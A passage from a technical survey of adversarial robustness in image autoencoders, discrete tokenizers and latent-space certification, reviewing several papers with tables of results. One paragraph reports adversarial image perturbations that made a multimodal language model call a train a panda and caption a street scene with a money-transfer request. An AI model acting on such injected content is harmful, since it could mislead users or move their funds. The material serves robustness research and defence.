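| Clean images, ImageNet: FID | lower | 3.71 | 3.09 |
| Editing, PhotoGuard: FID | lower | 221 | 68 |
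| Editing, Mist: FID | lower | 146 | 61 |
| Editing, Glaze: FID | lower | 86 | 57 |

SRL-VAE thus removes much of the protection that these tools give. The edits used only 100 pictures, too few for a reliable FID, but the differences for PhotoGuard and Mist are large. PhotoGuard did far more damage to the original encoder here than in Qiu and colleagues' tests, but it had twice the budget, 16/255, and the edits added less noise to the code.

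The paper reports no attack recomputed against the new encoder, which leaves an important gap in the evidence of robustness. Its tests cover the case of an artist who protected a picture before SRL-VAE existed. With a copy of SRL-VAE, an artist could compute a new perturbation against it, which might protect the picture better.

### Does robustness still cost quality?

In Lipschitz-VAEs, a tighter limit on stretching made the model more robust but its reconstructions worse. SRL-VAE appears to improve both, apart from a slightly worse LPIPS. But the gain in quality may have nothing to do with the attacks. The new encoder had extra training on pixel error and LPIPS, whereas the original training also rewarded reconstructions that a second network couldn't distinguish from real images. The paper doesn't report fine-tuning an encoder with the same loss on clean images, which would show how much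 the extra training contributes.

The paper's ablations also show a trade-off. Removing the term that keeps the encoder close to the original raised PSNR on COCO to 26.55 but worsened FID to 15.46 and LPIPS to 0.23. Lowering α also made the encoder more robust, with PSNR on images protected by PhotoGuard rising from 21.79 at α = 0.1 to 27.23 at α = 0.01 and 28.38 at α = 0.001. The researchers chose α = 0.01 to preserve quality on clean images.

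Xu and colleagues' results on small models had already suggested that adversarial training reduces reconstruction quality less than training for provable robustness does. SRL-VAE has no proof of robustness, so its results don't contradict the trade-off in Lipschitz-VAEs.

### Do discrete codes help?

Some image models use discrete codes. The encoder outputs a list of vectors, and a quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Each entry's position in the codebook is called a token, and the whole system is called a tokenizer.

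Quantization can remove a perturbation or enlarge it. Suppose a codebook has two entries, 0 and 1. If a perturbation moves the encoder's output from 0.3 to 0.4, the quantizer returns 0 both times. If it moves the encoder's output from 0.45 to 0.55, the quantizer's output jumps from 0 to 1, a change ten times as large.

The quantizer also blocks gradients, because a small enough change in its input leaves its output unchanged. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, got around this in two ways. Their main attack ignores the quantizer and maximises the total squared distance that the encoder's vectors move. It needs no labels or access to the models that use the tokens. To attack a whole system, they used a straight-through estimator, which applies the quantizer normally in the forward pass but treats it as the identity when computing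 gradients.

Discrete codes gave almost no protection. UniTok, a tokenizer that can also classify images, averaged 84.1% accuracy on three datasets. Attacks on the whole system with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 reduced this to 0%.

The defence resembles SRL-VAE. Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned only the encoder, to keep its vectors for an attacked image close to the original encoder's vectors for the clean image. They trained on ImageNet without labels, then put the new encoder back into larger systems without changing anything else. The table gives average accuracy (%) for encoders trained with a budget of 8/255. FuseLIP combines images and text in one representation, and UniTok-MLLM is a language model that answers questions about images.

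| System | Original: no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | Fine-tuned: no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 |
| FuseLIP | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 72.2 | 55.2 | 38.3 |
| UniTok-MLLM | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 59.1 | 47.1 | 39.4 |

The robustness carried over to tasks not used in fine-tuning, but accuracy on clean images fell by 5 to 8 percentage points. A training budget of 16/255 was too large for UniTok. It reduced clean accuracy to 66.7% and led to lower accuracy under attack than a budget of 12/255.

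The attacks could also control the language model's output. Bhagwatkar and colleagues made UniTok-MLLM describe a train as a panda by matching the vectors of a target image. With access to the whole model, they made it caption a street scene with a request to transfer money, similar to the scenario Kos and colleagues had imagined for two people sharing a VAE. The fine-tuned encoder prevented both attacks in the examples Bhagwatkar and colleagues show.

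An attack can fool a classifier without doing much damage to the reconstruction. Attacks aimed at the wrong label left UniTok's reconstructions close to the original, while attacks aimed at another image's vectors moved them towards that image. With the same budgets, TiTok's reconstructions became badly distorted, but the subjects in FlexTok's were still recognisable. The number of changed tokens is not a reliable measure of damage to the output, because even attacks that failed to fool FuseLIP changed about 125 of TiTok's 128 tokens.

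### A discrete filter for radio signals

A direct comparison seems to favour discrete codes over continuous ones. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, trained a classifier to recognise six types of radio signal. They then attacked signals using projected gradient descent (PGD) with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, passed them through either a VAE or a VQ-VAE, and gave the reconstructions to the classifier.

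| Defence | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| None | about 33% |
| VAE before the classifier | 54% |
| VQ-VAE before the classifier | over 95% |
| Quantizer inside the classifier | about 90% |

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic call the attacks white-box, but the formulas use only the weights of the classifier under attack. The attack on the plain classifier therefore didn't differentiate through any part of the VQ-VAE, including its quantizer. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space*, an earlier study by the same group, states that the researchers attacked the classifier first and then passed the same signals through the VQ-VAE. The figures of 95% and 54% measure how well each autoencoder filters out a perturbation designed for another network, not which autoencoder is harder to attack.

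Attacking the classifier with a built-in quantizer is different because the gradients have to pass through the quantizer, and the paper doesn't explain how they did. If they were zero or misleading, the 90% could result from gradient masking. The quantizer also chooses codebook entries at random, with nearer entries more likely, which makes the gradients noisy. A fairer test would repeat the attack with a straight-through estimator and average the gradient over many random draws.

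The VQ-VAE's advantage as a filter may also come from compression. It describes each signal with 64 tokens from a codebook of 128, which is 448 bits, or about 1/146 of the signal's original size. Before quantization, its encoder turns a signal of 2,048 numbers into 32,768. If the VAE's code was that large, it could preserve much more of the perturbation than the 64 tokens can. Comparing the VQ-VAE with a VAE whose code carries about as much information would separate the effect of compression from that of discreteness.

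### Certificates at this scale

None of these studies of image generators, tokenizers or radio signals proves a limit on the damage an attack can do. Such a certificate may exist elsewhere, but the methods that work for small VAEs would be hard to apply to Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. CIVET took hours to train on CIFAR10 images, and a 512 by 512 image has 256 times as many pixels.

Center smoothing would work with the existing network, but only for tiny perturbations. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a colour picture of this size allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 27.8. With Kumar and Goldstein's main settings, covering that norm would require noise with a standard deviation of about 10 in every pixel value, ten times the range from black to white. Their largest budget for images, an ℓ2 norm of 1, would cover a change of less than a third of a grey level to every pixel value.

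## What happens to a latent-space certificate when the encoder or decoder is fragile?

A certificate can start from a region of latent space instead of a set of input images. A latent code contains far fewer numbers than an image, and moving through latent space can change a picture in ways that are hard to describe in pixels, such as turning a person's head. But the resulting proof covers the images that the decoder generates from that region, and whether it also covers an attacked photograph depends on the encoder and decoder.

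### What the proof covers

Take a test image x, a VAE with encoder mean μ and decoder g, and a classifier h. The procedure has three steps:

1. Encode x to get the code μ(x).
2. Choose a region around that code, such as the ball of radius R.
3. Prove that the classifier gives the same answer on everything the decoder makes from that region.

In symbols, the claim is

h(g(z)) = h(g(μ(x))) for every z with ‖z − μ(x)‖₂ ≤ R.

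The proof covers only decoded images, and the test image itself may not be one, because a reconstruction is rarely exact. Whether the proof covers a perturbed image x + d depends on how the system uses the VAE. If the system reconstructs every image before classifying it, the proof covers x + d whenever μ(x + d) lies in the region. If the classifier receives x + d itself instead of its reconstruction, the proof doesn't cover x + d, even when μ(x + d) lies in the region. Covering it would also require a proof that the classifier gives an image and its reconstruction the same label.

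According to *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020), someone who trusts the generator can use such a proof to check the classifier, and vice versa. Someone who trusts neither learns only that the two are consistent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that when a proof fails, a person can inspect the counterexample to see which model is at fault. A successful proof produces no counterexample, so a fault that makes the proof easier can go unnoticed.

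### When an attacked image encodes outside the region

Suppose that the system reconstructs every image from its mean code, and that the encoder mean has Lipschitz constant b. A perturbation d then moves the code by at most b‖d‖₂, so a latent radius R covers every input perturbation with

‖d‖₂ ≤ R / b.

A latent radius of 0.5 with b = 5 covers an input radius of 0.1. On MNIST, that allows a change of about 0.0036 in every pixel, slightly less than one grey level. With b = 50, the input radius is only 0.01.

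A latent-space certificate gives no input radius unless b, a bound on the encoder's slope, is known. An encoder built from ordinary linear and ReLU layers has a finite b, so some positive input radius exists, but the proof doesn't give its size. Estimating b from the slopes at a few images is unreliable because the encoder may be steeper elsewhere. Suppose the certified latent radius is 0.5 and the steepest slope found is 5, which gives an estimated input radius of 0.1. If b is really 50, a perturbation of norm 0.1 could move the code by 5, ten times the certified latent radius. The proof would still be correct, but it would not cover the attacker's image.

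A latent radius also means little by itself, because latent space has no fixed scale. If we multiply the encoder's output by 10 and divide the decoder's input by 10, every reconstruction from a mean code stays the same. The certified latent radius rises from 0.5 to 5, but b rises from 5 to 50, so the input radius is still 0.1.

Random codes reduce the input radius further. With ten latent coordinates and a constant standard deviation of 0.1 in each, a perturbation that moves the mean by the full 0.5 leaves only about 18% of the sampled codes inside the ball. To keep about 95% inside, the mean can move by only about 0.2, which lowers the input radius from 0.1 to 0.04. CIVET avoids this problem by accounting for the noise when it chooses its support sets.

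In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) call an encoding incomplete if some images that the proof should cover have codes outside the region. An attacker could exploit those images. They call an encoding loose if the region also contains codes of images that it wasn't meant to cover, which can make a true claim harder to prove.

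A latent-space certificate can also be mapped back to the input without a Lipschitz constant. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) uses a convex encoder so that convex optimization can identify the original states that correspond to verified latent ones. One of its case studies compresses six numbers to two, which is a much smaller problem than compressing an image.

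### When the decoder is steep

If the decoder stretches some direction by a factor of 20, a latent ball of radius 0.5 contains codes whose images lie 10 away from the image at its center. That is further than a typical MNIST digit is from a blank image. The decoded images may then include other digits, and the proof rightly fails. Lu and Chen turned an ordinary VAE's digits almost entirely black by moving the code a distance of 1, so no useful classifier could give the same answer throughout a ball of that radius.

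Even when the classifier gives the same answer for every decoded image, the proof can fail because the bounds are too loose. Mirman and colleagues explain why this happens on a path between two codes. The decoded images follow a curve through pixel space, but many verifiers enclose that curve in a convex set, which must contain the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images. For a face and its mirror image, that average is a meaningless overlay of the two. Two precise convex methods proved nothing in a test on 100 pairs of MNIST images.

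Their own verifier, ApproxLine, follows the path itself. A linear layer keeps a straight segment straight, and ReLU bends it only where some coordinate crosses zero, so the verifier splits the segment at those points. The number of pieces can grow quickly, so it merges short neighbouring pieces into boxes.

In one example, a path has four pieces before ReLU and six after it. The verifier replaces five of the six with a box, which holds 60% of the path's probability. If every point in the box gets the right label, and some point on the remaining piece gets the wrong label, the verifier can immediately report that the label is right for at least 60% of the path.

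Mirman and colleagues applied this to autoencoders of CelebA faces, with a decoder of 74,128 neurons and an attribute detector of 24,676. For 100 pairs of faces, ApproxLine took under 30 seconds to bound, to within 0.002, the average share of the path on which attributes stayed the same. On the path from one face to its mirror image, it proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes never changed. On a path that added a moustache to another face, it proved the same for 30 attributes. The label "no beard" held on between 83.522% and 83.528% of that path. An attacker who could choose the code could change that label by picking a single point from the other 16%.

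These proofs concern gradual changes to a picture, not adversarial perturbations. A path is a line in a latent space of 32 or 64 dimensions, and almost any small change to the input would move its code off that line.

Regions with some width are harder to verify. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri and colleagues verified boxes of codes for a decoder with only about 10,000 activations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with an image generator that takes five inputs, one for the distance to a car and four for the surroundings. The task is to prove that a second network's distance estimate is roughly right for every image generated within small ranges of those inputs. Stable Diffusion's latent code has more than three thousand times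 as many values as this generator's input.

### When the decoder ignores part of the code

The certificate is easier to prove when the decoder responds weakly to the code. Suppose an image has one pixel, and the classifier labels the image "bright" if the pixel's value is above 0.5. The table shows how the certified latent radius depends on the decoder when the central code is 0.

| Decoder output | Largest latent radius |
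|---|---|
| 0.8 + z | 0.3 |
| 0.8 + 0.1z | 3 |
| 0.8 | unlimited |

The classifier is the same in every row. In the last one, the proof tests it on a single image, however large the region.

A real decoder may ignore some latent directions. For example, if it never generates eyeglasses, a proof over the region may suggest that the classifier is robust to eyeglasses, although no point in the region decodes to a picture of a person wearing them. Hanspal and Lomuscio say this may happen because the encoder maps all variations of an attribute to the same code, or because the decoder isn't expressive enough to reproduce them.

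This fault is harder to notice than a steep decoder because the proof succeeds instead of failing. One can look for it by decoding many codes from the region and checking that the images vary as intended. A lower limit on the decoder's stretching, like that of Kinoshita and colleagues, would rule it out.

### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid the decoder's faults by building the encoder on top of the classifier. They split the classifier into early layers, which turn the image into features, and a task head, which turns the features into a label. An invertible encoding head maps the features to latent space. To verify a latent region, they run it backwards through the encoding head and then forwards through the task head. They use the decoder only to train the model and to turn counterexamples into images.

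If two variations of an image have the same code, they must also have the same features, because the encoding head is invertible. The classifier therefore gives them the same label, so treating them as one in the proof is correct. A decoder that omits eyeglasses can no longer produce a misleading proof. The verifier also has fewer layers to bound, but an inverse can be steep too. If the encoding head shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its size, the inverse stretches it by a factor of 100. For heads built from fully connected layers, Hanspal and Lomuscio say one must check the singular values.

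They acknowledge that their design doesn't make the encoding complete, so an attacked image can still have a code outside the region. They measure how well their regions capture the intended variations, but they don't prove that the regions capture all of them.

*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) also uses a proof that doesn't involve the decoder. Its classifier and generator share an encoder, and it computes interval bounds from a ball around the latent code directly to the label. The proof therefore covers any real image whose code is in the ball. But without a limit on how sharply the code can change with the input, it doesn't give a radius in input space either.

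### Carrying the radius back through an orthogonal encoder

Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, limit the encoder's Lipschitz constant L. Their encoder is the first part of an ordinary classifier, so there is no VAE and no decoder. They add Gaussian noise to the encoder's output, run only the remaining layers on the noisy copies, and take a vote. The usual smoothing theorem gives a certified radius R in latent space, which implies a radius of R/L in input space. They build the encoder from orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort activations, which keep L at most 1, so R is also a valid input radius.

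The published theorem defines L as the classifier's constant, but the proof uses the encoder's. The encoder's constant is the correct one because the layers after the encoder don't affect how far a perturbation moves the latent features.

Zeng and colleagues also state that their encoder preserves the distance between any two inputs exactly. GroupSort doesn't, because it turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 1). This doesn't affect the certificate, which only requires that distances never grow.

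The table compares adding noise to the pixels with adding it after the encoder, which replaced about half of the network's residual blocks. The radius is an average over test images, and the time is for certifying one image.

| Dataset and noise τ | Average radius: pixels | Latent | Accuracy: pixels | Latent | Seconds: pixels | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 0.25 | 0.472 | 0.444 | 80.8% | 77.6% | 11.2 | 7.9 |
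| CIFAR10, 0.5 | 0.564 | 0.533 | 68.2% | 66.7% | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR10, 1 | 0.532 | 0.524 | 49.4% | 50.7% | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.654 | 0.532 | 73.9% | 69.7% | 99.8 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.166 | 1.063 | 71.9% | 68.5% | 87.7 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet, 1 | 2.123 | 1.854 | 69.2% | 65.1% | 87.9 | 46.9 |

Latent noise cut the time by 30 to 39% on CIFAR10 and by about half on ImageNet. It lowered the average radius by 2 to 6% on CIFAR10 and by 9 to 19% on ImageNet. The time fell because fewer layers had to be run, not because the space was smaller. On CIFAR10, the latent space had a reported 32,768 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for the input.

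The ImageNet figures are best used only to compare the two methods, because Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was right on 44% of ImageNet images with τ = 1, far below the 69% here. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Extending the orthogonal part of the network saves more time but lowers accuracy. With 13 of 18 blocks replaced, certifying a CIFAR10 image took about 6 seconds, but accuracy without noise fell from 93% to 79%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that deep orthogonal networks are harder to train and can represent less.

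This design solves the problem of codes that leave the region, and it has no decoder to introduce faults. The same argument could apply to a Lipschitz-VAE whose reconstructions go to a classifier, with the VAE's own fixed noise producing the vote. With b = 5, a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate, and 90% of the reconstructions labelled "7", the latent radius is 0.128 and the input radius is about 0.026.

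### Learning the set of perturbations

In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter use a latent region to define what the attacker may do, instead of trying to cover a ball of pixel changes. They test how well the region matches real perturbations such as fog or a change of lighting.

They train a conditional VAE on pairs of images, a clean image x and a perturbed version of it, x̃. The encoder sees both images. A second network, the prior network, sees only x and outputs a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x). The decoder receives a code together with x and tries to produce x̃. The learned perturbation set for x is

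{ g(z, x) : z = m(x) + s(x) · u, ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }.

They choose ε by encoding all the pairs in a validation set and taking the largest distance from the prior network's mean, measured in its standard deviations. They considered a set that is too large safer than one that omits real perturbations.

They prove that good training makes the set contain a close approximation of x̃. If the squared reconstruction error averages E over the encoder's Gaussian, a ball holding a fraction 1 − α of that Gaussian must contain a code with an error of at most E/(1 − α). For example, if the average is 0.9 and the ball holds 90%, some code in the ball has an error of 1 or less. The KL term then limits how far this code can be from the prior network's mean. The result depends on the reconstruction error and KL divergence for the pair in question, so one has to measure both again on new images.

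The theorem doesn't limit how wrong the other images in the set can be. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error that forms a narrow spike, with a height of 10 and a base from −0.01 to 0.01. Its average under a standard Gaussian is only about 0.04. A decoder can therefore be very steep in places and still train well.

They measured coverage on test pairs. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel between x̃ and three images from the set: the closest one that a search found, a random one, and the furthest one that an attack found.

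| Perturbations | ε | Closest | Random | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation, size and position | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR10: 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Photographs under 25 lighting conditions | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07 in each value, more than twice the budget of 8/255 that is common in attacks on classifiers. A classifier that is right on every image in the set could therefore still fail on the real foggy picture nearby. The figures are also averages, and an attacker would look for the perturbations that the set covers worst.

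Wong and Kolter applied randomized smoothing to the latent code u to certify a CIFAR10 classifier. They report accuracy at latent radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of the corrupted images, respectively.

| Noise in u | Accuracy on clean images | On corrupted images | Certified at 2.7 | At 3.9 | At 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
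| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The 86.7% certified accuracy at radius 2.7 may be a copying error. It equals the clean accuracy exactly, which would mean that every correctly classified image had a radius of at least 2.7, although more than half of them had a radius below 3.9.

The certificates cover only the milder corruptions. A radius of 3.9 includes most examples of defocus blur and JPEG compression, but even a radius of 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow. In the lighting experiment, a network that labels the material in each pixel had a certified accuracy of 12.4% at a radius that contains half of the lighting changes.

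This design defines the threat as a set of decoded images, so it needs no Lipschitz constant for the encoder. It measures coverage instead of checking whether an attacked image encodes inside the region. Measuring coverage can also reveal a decoder that ignores important directions, because such a decoder couldn't reproduce the different corruptions. A steep decoder can still make the certified radius small.

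The certificate also covers a different vote from the one a user runs on a corrupted image. The smoothing proof compares votes over codes near 0 with votes over codes near the attacker's u, and in both cases the decoder receives the clean image x. A user who has only the foggy picture can't run the second vote, so the prediction procedure gives the decoder the foggy picture and adds random corruptions on top of the fog. This vote would match the second one if applying one corruption after another added their codes, but training doesn't require this.
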